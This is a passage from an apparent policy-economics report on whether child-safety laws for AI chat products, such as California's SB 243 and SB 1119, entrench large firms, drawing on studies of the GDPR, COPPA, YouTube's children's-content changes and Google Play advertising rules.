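The model also predicts that free services will suffer most, since they cannot cut their price to make up for the trouble of consenting. A companion app that sells subscriptions could offer a discount. Campbell and colleagues assume that users care about this trouble but not about how firms use their data. They therefore leave out the possibility that legal protection makes people more willing to try an unknown service.

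### Forces that work against large firms

Rules can also cost large firms more than small ones, or make entry easier.

Large firms face the highest maximum fines under the GDPR, but small firms can face higher ones relative to their turnover. Before the GDPR, maximum fines for privacy violations in EU countries typically ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. Under the GDPR they can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*). The ceiling therefore rises with turnover only above €500 million. A firm with €2 million in turnover faces a ceiling of €20 million, ten times its annual turnover. The EU's AI Act avoids this by applying the lower of its two limits to small and medium-sized firms.

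Large firms are also more attractive to sue. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the market leader, which can afford to pay damages. A small operator is less likely to attract a prosecutor's attention, but a single case could put it out of business, so legal risk does not clearly favour large or small firms.

Large firms pay more in total for per-user compliance costs. This leaves small firms no better off relative to large ones, but it reduces what the largest firms can gain from the law.

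Legal standards can also help newcomers earn trust. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) gives the example of hygiene rules, which may make diners more willing to try a new, small restaurant. Similarly, a parent who knows that every chat product must have a crisis protocol might let a teenager try an unfamiliar product. Independent audits could have the same effect, but California's audit duty does not apply to smaller operators until 2032. Until then, large companies will have an audit to show parents, while most newcomers will have one only if they pay for it voluntarily.

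Finally, a single law can reduce a startup's legal work by replacing many that it would otherwise have to study. Peukert and colleagues note that EU legislators meant the GDPR to harmonise national privacy laws that differed considerably. American states, by contrast, have so far passed differing chat laws. A federal law that replaced them could lower fixed costs even if it were stricter than most of them.

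### Operators and developers

These effects should fall mainly on small operators. The chat laws hardly matter to a company trying to rival OpenAI or Google as a developer. If training a frontier model cost $100 million, a low figure for 2026, the hypothetical $500,000 compliance bill would add 0.5%. Most companies already lack the money, chips and skilled researchers to compete. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) mentions both the scale of models and the cost of compliance as sources of concentration, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure either.

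For a small operator, $500,000 can be more than its whole budget. Operators that rent their models are also more exposed because their margins are thinner. Suppose a user brings in $20 a year. A developer running its own chat product spends $8 on computing for that user, keeps the $12 margin from the first example and breaks even at 50,000 users. An operator that pays $13 to rent the same model has a $7 margin and needs 100,000 users. These figures are also invented, but they show that a developer's prices help determine which operators can afford to comply with a legal duty.

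Operators may also find it hard to move to a cheaper model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an operator that gets better with experience at adapting a particular developer's model. When little of that experience carries over to another model, the operator has a reason to stay. A switch may also require a new risk assessment, which would give the operator another reason to stay.

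Financial help for operators may partly end up with developers. In Xu and colleagues' model, a subsidy for an operator's use of AI can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. This happens only under some conditions, notably when the developer would otherwise have kept its fee low to retain the operator. A state that paid part of small operators' costs might therefore need to monitor the prices those operators pay for models.

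### What studies of the whole economy found

Economists disagree about whether regulation in general weighs more heavily on small firms.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how much firms spend on staff for regulatory compliance. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with payroll data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined. Evergreen Economics used the lower figure in its estimate for California.

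The share of wages that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. At around that size, the share was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was still about 25% higher than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to exemptions for small businesses, and the fall to large firms' ability to hand compliance to specialists. They found no sizable role for differences in how strictly regulators treat firms of different sizes.

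This result is less reassuring for small chat operators than it seems. SB 243 has no size threshold, so small firms don't get the exemptions that reduce their burden under other rules. The study also leaves out firms that founders decided not to start, and payments to outside lawyers and consultants. Surveys cited in the study put these payments at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a five-person startup with no compliance staff probably relies on outside help much more.

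Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023) found that regulation cost small firms an average of $9,093 per employee and large firms $5,246. Singla used machine learning to extract federal agencies' own cost estimates from regulatory documents published between 1970 and 2018. When regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large firms in the same industry, state and year. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which suggests that the costs themselves caused the change.

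Singla attributes 31% to 37% of the rise in US market power to regulation. This estimate is less certain than the comparisons between firms it is based on, because it assumes that effects measured within an industry add up across the whole economy. Doubling regulatory costs also has only a small effect on jobs, but a new set of duties could multiply those costs many times in a young industry with few existing rules.

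The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Singla uses what agencies expected compliance to cost, while Trebbi and colleagues use payroll data to measure what firms spent. A small firm that ignores a rule is therefore counted as bearing the full cost in Singla's data and none of it in the payroll data. If many small chat operators ignore the new laws, fewer will close than if they complied, but their users will go without the protections.

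Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that increases in federal regulation had no significant effect on the rate at which new workplaces opened, even after a delay of up to two years. They counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations, estimated which of 75 industries each passage applied to, and compared the results with business data for 1999 to 2013. Job creation in large firms was slightly higher where regulation had increased.

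An earlier study by Bailey and Thomas used similar data and found that 10% more regulation went with 0.5% fewer new firms. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, traced the conflict with Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result to how each pair measured new businesses. Bailey and Thomas used the number of new businesses, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok divided that number by the number of existing workplaces. A fall of two percentage points in the share of workplaces that are new each year halves openings in an industry where that share is 4%, but cuts them by a fifth where it is 10%. Chambers and colleagues published through the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute that also produces the regulation data used in both studies.

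Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data cannot rule out an effect as small as the one Bailey and Thomas found, which was half a per cent fewer openings. That would lower the average startup rate of 10.6% by about 0.05 percentage points. Based on Goldschlag and Tabarrok's standard error, the effect of 10% more regulation could plausibly be anywhere between a fall of 0.13 points and a rise of 0.26.

Researchers also disagree about whether regulation closes existing firms. Macedoni and Weinberger report more closures in industries where regulation increased, entirely among small firms, but say this does not prove that regulation caused them. When Chambers and colleagues re-ran the Bailey and Thomas analysis on several versions of the data, more regulation was usually associated with fewer openings and less hiring, but not with more closures. If the chat laws follow that pattern, their main effect will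 be to keep new products from launching, which would not show up in a count of closed apps.

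## What the GDPR did to competition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers firms in the EU that handle personal data, and firms elsewhere that target people there. Personal data includes the cookie identifiers and IP addresses that websites use to recognise visitors. A firm needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, to use personal data, and it may use only as much as its purpose requires. It must also keep the data secure, report breaches, and let people see, correct and delete their data.

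Like SB 243, the GDPR places its main duties on firms of every size, so it is a useful test of whether user-protection laws strengthen the biggest companies. Its effects are hard to measure because almost every firm that researchers might use as a comparison also had to obey it.

### Google's gain among website suppliers

The most direct evidence on concentration comes from the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media buttons. When a browser loads a site's home page, it contacts these vendors' servers, so researchers can count the vendors each site uses. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, did this for 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They loaded each home page up to 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection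 that appeared to be in France.

One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three quarters of the drop came between the scan of 23–24 May and the next one, which began on 25 May. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, but few other causes could explain a drop timed so closely to the deadline.

Sites tended to keep their largest vendors, so concentration rose. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between sites and vendors. On that measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Although 17% may sound large, the increase was only 25 points on a scale that runs to 10,000.

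The index is low partly because each vendor is counted separately, so Google Analytics and Google's advertising platform appear as two competitors. All of Google's vendors together held 28.8% of the links before the GDPR and 31.9% a week later, while Facebook's share went from 3.4% to 3.6%. If Google and Facebook are each counted as one firm, these figures imply an HHI of about 860 before and 1,050 after. The HHI therefore rose by roughly 190 points, or 22%, but stayed well below 1,800, the level above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated.

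Leaving out Google and Facebook, the HHI fell from 46.0 to 43.2. The smaller vendors therefore did not consolidate, as they might have if compliance costs had mainly driven out the smallest of them. Google and Facebook widened their lead over the other vendors while the market shrank. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and the proportion using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

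Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing one, and then dropped only one of the two, 98.9% dropped the competitor. They did this even though keeping Google's platform meant extra work, since Google had not joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent choices.

The overall rise in concentration lasted less than seven months. The table shows the HHI for all vendors and for four kinds of vendor.

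| Market | Before the GDPR | One week after | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |
| Privacy compliance | 3,925 | 4,116 | 5,985 |

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, published in 2023, found that the overall changes after the GDPR had faded by the end of 2018. The average site was then using as many vendors as it had before the law. Advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained about 6% more concentrated.

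Weak enforcement may explain the rebound. In a draft of the paper, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) modelled a website that weighs the revenue a vendor brings in against the expected fine (4% of the site's revenue multiplied by the chance of being fined). When that chance seems higher, sites buy less from vendors, the highest-cost vendors lose their customers, and concentration rises. When sites stop expecting fines, the process reverses. EU regulators fined nobody over website vendors until December 2020, when the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

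The GDPR may also have caused a lasting loss in vendor use, despite the rebound. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the law, so without it the average site might have had 15 vendors by December instead of 14.5. Johnson and colleagues cannot separate that missing growth from other changes in a fast-moving industry, so they put most weight on the first week.

The last row of the table covers a very small market, the vendors that help sites comply with privacy law. The number of customers more than doubled within seven months, yet the market became far more concentrated. The chat laws are also creating demand for compliance services, namely age checks and audits. If those markets develop in the same way, small operators will have fewer suppliers to choose from and less bargaining power on price.

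Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found a much smaller rise in concentration. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after it, and counted vendors owned by the same company as one firm. After adjustment for existing trends, the HHI rose by 16 points from a base of 951, or 1.7%. When they excluded Google, they found no clear change.

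Peukert and colleagues collected their data from servers in California, so they mostly recorded how sites treated American visitors. The GDPR does not protect those visitors when the website is also outside the EU, which probably explains much of the gap between their 1.7% rise and the larger rise that Johnson and colleagues measured from France. Peukert and colleagues also had only 37 observations of the HHI, one for each date in their data.

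Google's market share grew most in the services where personal data mattered most. Peukert and colleagues estimate that it rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics, from 39.4%, and by 0.4 points in advertising, from 27.1%. It fell by 1.1 points in video players, where Google had held three quarters of the market. Less popular websites cut their vendors more sharply than popular websites did, which suggests that small organisations reacted most strongly to the legal risk.

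### Why websites kept Google

In *Data minimization & concentration*, a set of slides on the same research, Johnson and Shriver give three ways the GDPR could have favoured large vendors. Users might consent more readily to companies they recognise, large firms might have more resources for compliance, and websites might choose large vendors because they seem better or safer.

Johnson and colleagues tested the consent explanation, which is close to Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's theory that consent rules favour firms offering many services. They compared sites that used a consent or cookie notice tool with sites that did not. Market concentration (HHI) rose by 25 points in both groups, so consent had little to do with the increase. Few sites showed users a list of vendors, even after a second click, so users rarely had the chance to favour familiar names.

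Market concentration, measured by the HHI, rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably handled personal data, compared with 5.6% among the rest. This pattern is consistent with the GDPR making it riskier to use data from other companies, and with websites choosing vendors they trust to comply because a site can share responsibility for its vendors' violations.

### Apps that closed and apps that never launched

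Small consumer products, the closest parallel to small chat operators, disappeared in large numbers around the time the GDPR took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect.

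The apps that left had on average accounted for only 3.3% of usage, so users lost little. Janßen and colleagues put more weight on the drop in new launches, which they estimate at 47.2% after the GDPR. Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell almost as much, by 40%.

The fall in launches matters because developers cannot reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that raises costs can stop good ideas as well as weak ones. Usage of new apps per Android user fell by 45.3%, nearly the same proportion as launches. Janßen and colleagues use a model of how readily users switch between apps to predict that the fall in launches would cut the value users get from apps by 32% in the long run, but their data end five quarters after the law began.

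In a response to the study, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) contest the attribution to the GDPR, arguing that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was improving its detection of copycat and low-quality apps. The decline began eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, with more than 116,000 apps disappearing on 29 March 2018. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed that spring.

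Janßen and colleagues also lacked an unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia, the rate ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the law affected apps worldwide or something else, such as a clean-up by Google, affected them all. They argue that the law was the cause, partly because apps that asked for sensitive information such as location were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also pursuing apps that mishandled private data, which could also explain this difference.

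The evidence on new launches is stronger, because launches also halved on Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. The decline started before May 2018 on both stores, which is consistent with developers anticipating the law but also with a maturing market. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the GDPR, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These answers support attributing some of the fall to the GDPR, but far from all of it.

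Later work on apps has a similar problem. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reported that the economist Reinhold Kesler, one of the researchers on the Play Store study, followed a group of Apple apps after Apple restricted tracking. About 44% had left by March 2025, but the largest drop came in 2022, when Apple began removing inactive apps. Anyone who counts closed companion apps after the chat laws take effect will face the same problem, because Apple and Google can change their rules on AI apps at any time.

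### Investment, data and firm size

Investors also appear to have become more cautious about European startups. In a 2018 working paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology firms in the EU and the United States. They estimated that the GDPR reduced the weekly number of EU deals by 17.6% relative to American ones and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The comparison may exaggerate the global loss, because any money investors moved from the EU to the United States lowered the EU figure and raised the American benchmark. The estimates also cover only the law's first months, when investors knew least about how regulators would apply it.

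According to research reported by PPC Land, individual US venture investors concentrated their money more heavily in particular deals after the GDPR, especially deals involving EU firms. That would make it harder for an unproven company to raise money, even if total investment recovered.

Firms that collected data through other companies' websites lost some of it, but the remaining data became more valuable. Aridor, Che and Salz used records from an intermediary that tracked visitors across much of the online travel industry. The GDPR reduced the number of consumers the intermediary could observe by about 12.5%, as people used their new right to refuse tracking. The intermediary could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and advertisers paid more to reach them, which made up part of the loss. Some privacy-minded people had previously deleted their cookies, which made each of them look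 like several short-lived visitors. When these people opted out, the remaining records became cleaner. Because the study follows a single intermediary, it shows how one kind of firm adapted but not which firms gained market share.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) has the cleanest comparison group and covers one of the longest periods. It uses a global cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American firms.

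To turn these changes into a cost, they asked how much more expensive data would have to become for a firm to make the same choices. They first used changes in cloud prices to estimate how easily firms can replace data with computing, and found that firms have little room to do so. They then treated any remaining shift away from data after the GDPR as a response to a hidden price increase. By this method, the law made data 22.4% more expensive on average.

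The increase fell steadily with firm size, from 29% for the smallest fifth of firms to 14% for the largest fifth. The gap is similar to the one in Evergreen Economics' prices for age checks, so small firms can face higher running costs than large firms, on top of their fixed costs.

The GDPR raised firms' total costs much less than it raised the cost of data. For software companies, data became 28.1% more expensive, but the combined cost of data and computing rose by only 5.3% because data is a minor part of it. Data and computing make up about 11.8% of a software firm's spending, so its total costs rose by about 0.6%. The highest estimate for software firms was 1.57%, and the averages for services and manufacturing were below 0.2%.

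A 0.6% increase in running costs would rarely push a firm out of business. But Demirer and colleagues left out fixed compliance costs, such as legal work, and any effect on startups that never opened, so their study cannot test the break-even argument about fixed costs. The large difference between small and large firms may also still matter where margins are thin.

### Studies that found small effects or none

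Other researchers found little harm. *GDPR* (2025), a review of the economic literature by the French regulator CNIL, cites Frey and Presidente, who found that the profits of European technology firms fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall, and Lefrere and colleagues, who found no harm to European online publishers compared with American ones. A 2021 study by Zhuo and colleagues found no short-term effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because website vendors account for little of the internet's traffic.

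These results are consistent with the rise in Google's share. An industry's total sales can hold steady while business moves from small firms to large ones, and a stable network of cables and servers can carry the traffic of fewer companies. Few of these studies measured market shares.

CNIL enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in showing that the law does limited damage. But it accepts that large companies find compliance easier, and it cites research that found the law had a more positive effect on innovation at established firms than at others. It also warns against generalising from online advertising, which depends on personal data more than most industries do. Yun's review of the evidence, *A Report Card on the Impact of GDPR on Digital Markets* (2024), is more critical and calls the GDPR "a cautionary tale" for other jurisdictions.

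Critics complain both that the GDPR is costly to obey and that regulators hardly enforce it. CNIL also argues that these complaints cannot both be true in the same country at the same time. But they can be true of different firms. A cautious startup might pay for legal advice while a less careful competitor ignores the rules, in which case weak enforcement puts the startup at a disadvantage.

Enforcement also varied by country. In a 2020 survey by the EU's central privacy board, 21 of 30 national regulators said they did not have enough staff, money or technical resources. Johnson and colleagues found that websites in countries with stricter regulators restored fewer vendors during 2018, although the differences were modest.

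None of these studies covers concentration over the long run. Both studies of website vendors end in 2018, before the first large fines for cookies. Any effect on advertising could have grown or disappeared since then.

### How far the comparison with chat laws holds

The website studies are more relevant to developers than to operators. A website choosing its vendors is much like an operator choosing a model to rent, since both depend on a supplier and are legally responsible for what the supplier does. Fear of liability led websites to keep Google. It could likewise lead a small companion app to rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of a less familiar developer, even if the app survives.

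Such a shift would probably be slower than the one in May 2018, when the average website had more than 14 vendors and could delete one in minutes. An operator usually depends on a few models at most, and switching models may require a new risk assessment under SB 1119. Developers would gain mostly when new operators choose their first model, so the change would take years to appear in the figures.

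The GDPR's effect on data is a weaker parallel for chat laws. The law made it riskier for websites to pass personal data to outside companies. Google could replace the data it lost more easily than its smaller rivals could, because it also collects data directly from users of its search engine, video site and other services. Chat laws, however, mostly regulate how a product behaves. A large company has no existing substitute for a crisis protocol, so it has to build one, as a startup does, though it can spread the cost over more users.

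The scarce input in generative AI is also different. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) calls computing power the most significant bottleneck, and the chat laws do not restrict it. So the 5.6% rise in concentration among vendors that probably did not handle personal data is a better guide to the chat laws than the 17% headline rise. The 5.6% figure still comes from a different industry and a single week.

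Some parts of the chat laws restrict data, notably SB 1119's rules on children's chats and long-term memory. A company that also runs a search engine or a social network can still learn about young users through those services, as far as other laws allow, but a companion app whose only user data comes from conversations has no such alternative. This is the closest match to the GDPR's effect on data, but it applies only to operators that admit children.

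The app study is more relevant to small operators because it covers consumer products with few users, little revenue and no legal staff, like much of the companion market. Janßen and colleagues found that apps with in-app purchases were less likely to leave. In their survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue under the GDPR. A companion app that sells subscriptions therefore looks more like the apps that stayed, and a free, ad-funded app such as Dootchi looks more like those that left. However, the GDPR reduced what developers could earn from users of all ages, whereas most of the revenue that chat laws put at risk comes from minors.

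The GDPR ties its largest fines to worldwide revenue, so a website with only a few European visitors risked a large fine by continuing to serve them. Johnson and colleagues found that such sites cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. SB 1119 instead sets its penalties per affected child, so an operator with few Californian children risks smaller penalties and has less reason to withdraw.

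California's SB 243 also relies less on regulators, because it lets injured users sue. The GDPR's effect on website vendors faded while authorities issued few fines. Under SB 243, lawyers who expect a share of the damages can bring cases even when a state agency lacks staff. If the courts allow many such claims, the pressure on operators could last longer than it did on websites in 2018, and so could any advantage for large firms.

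The app study also suggests that a law can reduce launches months before it takes effect, because developers planning new apps have to look ahead. Owners of existing apps already know what their apps earn, so they can wait until the law takes effect before deciding whether to close them. For SB 1119, launches may slow before July 2027 and closures may cluster around that date. Laws that had not yet taken effect could therefore have contributed a little to the shortage of newcomers in Moore's October ranking.

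Most American states have no chat law, so they could provide the control group that most GDPR studies lacked, unless operators apply California's rules to all their American users. In that case, people in other states would get the same protections, and comparing states would miss most of the effect. Peukert and colleagues found a similar spillover from the GDPR. Websites outside the EU cut their vendors even for visitors outside the EU, whom the law did not protect.

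## What children's privacy rules did to small producers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, restricts the data that online services may collect from children under 13. Unlike the GDPR, it applies to children's products but not to similar products for teenagers and adults, so researchers could compare the two groups of products when enforcement suddenly tightened in 2019.

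### What COPPA requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed COPPA rule and enforces it alongside the states. An operator must notify parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects a child's personal information, and must let parents see and delete the data. Since 2013, personal information has included the cookie numbers and device identifiers that advertisers use to follow a person from one service to another.

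Under COPPA, a parent's credit card payment counts as consent, so paid services can get consent easily. A free service would need a signed form or a phone call, which costs more than most children's products earn per user. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *COPPAcalypse?* that COPPA therefore, in practice, bans personalised advertising in free products for children. A free companion app funded by advertising has no cheap way to comply, unlike one that sells subscriptions to parents.

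The law covers services "directed to children" and any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13. Chat products can fall under either test.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the requirements and set a deadline of 22 April 2026 for complying with most of them. Personal information now includes government identity numbers and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. Operators need a written security programme and a written policy on how long they keep data, and they must get separate consent before passing most children's data to other companies. Much of the added expense is a fixed cost.

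The FTC estimated that its 2013 amendments would cost each existing operator about $6,200 a year and each new one about $18,700, three times as much. In 2026 prices, the cost for a new operator would be roughly $26,000, close to the $28,700 average that Evergreen Economics calculated for SB 976.

These estimates measure only part of the burden. The FTC prepares them under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so its *Supplemental Supporting Statement for Final Rule Amendments* (2025) covers record-keeping, disclosure and reporting. The estimates leave out lost advertising revenue, which was probably the main cause of the decline found in one of the two best studies of COPPA's effects and may have contributed to the decline found in the other.

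### The YouTube settlement

In September 2019, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos "made for kids" and removed features that relied on personal data, including notifications about new videos. The changes applied worldwide and to viewers of every age. One children's creator told researchers that advertising prices on its channel fell by 73%.

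Johnson, Lin and colleagues followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. They compared 697 channels that had made only children's videos with 3,772 that had made none. After the change, the children's channels released 18% fewer videos than the comparison group's trend implied, and their views fell by 20%. They also reused more old material and wrote fewer captions by hand.

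The smallest channels lost the most. The table compares the smallest and largest quarters of the children's channels, ranked by subscribers.

| Effect of the settlement | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −24.2% | −11.1% |
| Views | −35.6% | +1.5% |
| New subscriptions | −46.3% | +2.1% |

The two small gains in the last column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table leaves out hobbyists, since even its "smallest" channels were among the world's top 100,000. During 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels released nothing, compared with 5.1% of the channels that made no children's videos.

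The published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, by Johnson, Lin and colleagues, also reports that production and viewing became more concentrated among the top children's channels. The large percentage losses among the smallest channels can make this change look bigger than it was, because those channels had few views to lose. For example, if the smallest quarter of channels held 2% of all views, a 35.6% loss would shift less than one percentage point of total views.

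Concentration could have risen or fallen when YouTube removed ad targeting and personalised recommendations at the same time. One theory holds that better ad targeting helps large creators most, since they gain more from higher ad prices, so removing it should have narrowed their lead. Personalised recommendations steer viewers to obscure channels that suit them, so removing those should have widened it. Johnson, Lin and colleagues could not separate the two effects, but the largest channels' lead grew, which suggests that becoming harder to find was an important part of the harm to small producers. SB 1119's default ban on push notifications to children could have a similar effect, because people open ChatGPT out of habit but may need a reminder to open a little-known companion app.

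A second study of the settlement, by Tobias Kircher and Jens Foerderer, found a different pattern in 1,676 educational channels. Uploads fell by 9.6%, but subscriptions rose for the least popular channels and fell for the others. Johnson, Lin and colleagues point out that this study excluded channels that had closed, which would make small channels look healthier. Their own sample has a milder form of the same problem. They drew it from a list of the top channels in June 2021, which left out channels that had collapsed by then, so the true losses among small channels may be larger. They also did not measure how many new channels were never started.

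Advertisers may also have moved money from children's videos to the comparison channels, which would widen the measured gap. Johnson, Lin and colleagues checked this by comparing the children's channels' output with their output a year earlier, and the estimated fall was almost identical.

The results concern competition among creators on a single platform and do not show whether YouTube gained or lost ground against other video services. YouTube, which the FTC had accused, made a single payment, while the creators lost income for as long as the new rules lasted.

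### Google's ban on targeted advertising in children's games

In May 2019, under pressure from a complaint to the FTC, Google announced that apps for children in its Play Store could no longer use targeted advertising, and gave developers until September to comply. COPPA allows such advertising with a parent's consent, so Google's rule was stricter than the law.

*Ban Targeted Advertising?* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2024) compared 2,917 games rated for ages 10 and up, which a ban on targeted advertising covered, with 2,917 similar games rated for ages 13 and up, which it did not cover. The study followed both groups until March 2020. The ban made a game 16.7% less likely to receive new features in a given month. Affected games were also 10.9% more likely to disappear from the store, although Google may have removed some of them.

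The losses depended on the kind of developer:

- Games from developers whose whole portfolio fell under the ban became 35.4% less likely to get new features.
- For developers younger than the median, the fall was 33.3%.
- For developers that charged for none of their games, it was 22.9%.

Games in the top tenth for user ratings or demand received more new features after the ban. Kircher and Foerderer suggest that these games may have found other ways to make money or faced weaker competition. They did not measure concentration or compare small developers with large ones. Their evidence on newcomers is more direct and fits the prediction by Campbell and colleagues that privacy rules hurt young firms and specialists most.

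Developers that also had games outside the ban adapted by moving some of their work to those games. Likewise, 36% of the YouTube channels that had mixed children's and other videos stopped making children's videos, while only 2.3% of the purely children's channels switched to other content. A general assistant can similarly restrict what it offers to children and still serve everyone else, but a companion app built for teenagers has no other audience.

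The ban also made affected developers 36.3% less likely to release a new game in a given month. Kircher and Foerderer convert this into a loss of 65,712 games a year, but that total is less reliable than the percentage because they extrapolated from 396 developers to more than 54,000.

In both studies, producers lost a source of income. Chat laws take away less advertising money, and many chat products charge their users. In the games study, developers that charged for at least one game did better, but the advantage was not statistically significant after Kircher and Foerderer accounted for age and diversification. In their blog post *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising*, they write that developers told them switching to paid products was often not feasible. A free role-play app would probably have the same difficulty if it lost its young users' advertising revenue.

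### Widespread non-compliance

COPPA had been in force for almost twenty years when YouTube and Google acted, and many children's apps were apparently ignoring it. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps on Android. Their developers had all promised to comply with COPPA in order to join Google's family programme. The researchers ran each app for ten minutes on a modified phone while software tapped the screen at random, and recorded what data the app sent and to whom.

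Most of the apps were potentially in violation. The researchers' automated test tapped screens at random, which cannot give a parent's consent, so any data that needed consent should have stayed on the phone. Yet 4.4% of the apps collected the user's location or enough data to infer it, and 107 shared the device owner's email address. One developer, TinyLab, sent precise locations to advertisers from 81 of the 82 apps tested. The researchers call these violations "potential" because only a regulator or court can decide whether an app broke the law. The test probably missed some violations, since it failed to reach 39% of the screens that a human tester found.

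Most of the problems came from ready-made advertising and analytics packages, written by other companies, that developers had added to their apps. Many of these packages have a setting that turns off tracking for children, but most of the apps did not use it or did not pass it on correctly. About 19% collected personal data through packages whose terms banned their use in children's apps.

Small chat operators are in a similar position with the models they rent. A developer may supply a good self-harm filter or a stricter mode for teenagers, but the operator still has to switch it on and check that it works.

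Noura Alomar and Serge Egelman later surveyed and interviewed developers of children's apps to find out why so many did not comply. Egelman (2023), in *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA*, reports that 80% of those surveyed said they knew about COPPA. Many misunderstood its requirements or believed that someone else was checking their apps. Developers with more money hired auditing services, while smaller ones tended to assume that any app the app store accepted was compliant.

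Paid certification did not solve the problem. COPPA lets industry programmes certify services, and certified services gain protection from FTC action. Reyes and colleagues found no link between certification and whether an app appeared to comply. Egelman argues that certifiers have an incentive to protect the worst offenders, because companies with good practices have little reason to join. The 2025 amendments make the programmes publish their member lists and report more to the FTC. California's audits could develop the same weakness because operators will choose and pay their auditors, though the state will keep a registry of auditors.

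The best evidence on which firms comply comes from apps in general. In *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024) compared what 852 apps told users about advertising identifiers with what the apps actually sent to advertisers. About 40% sent identifiers they had said they would not send. Older apps and those with more than 10 million installations complied more often, but the number of ratings an app had made no difference. Breaking their promises earned the offending apps about 10% more advertising revenue on Apple devices and 70% more on Google's.

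### How weak enforcement changes the argument

A law that nobody enforces does little to entrench large companies, because small ones can ignore it. Egelman counts an average of two COPPA enforcement actions a year. Suppose both targeted apps among the 5,855 that Reyes and colleagues tested, and each ended in a payment of $360,000, the combined amount two app studios paid in 2015. The expected cost of breaking the law would then be about $120 per app per year. The FTC estimated in 2013 that compliance cost an existing operator about $6,200.

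As with the GDPR, weak enforcement puts the companies that obey at a disadvantage. If larger and older firms comply more often, as Kesler and colleagues found, weak enforcement may help small firms catch up. Regulators also tend to pursue well-known companies. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI.

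Small producers suffered when a platform enforced the rule for everyone at once. YouTube and Google Play could switch off a feature or remove an app without going to court. Google took down three children's apps, with 20 million downloads between them, for collecting personal data. Egelman reports that developers worry much more about removal from an app store than about regulators.

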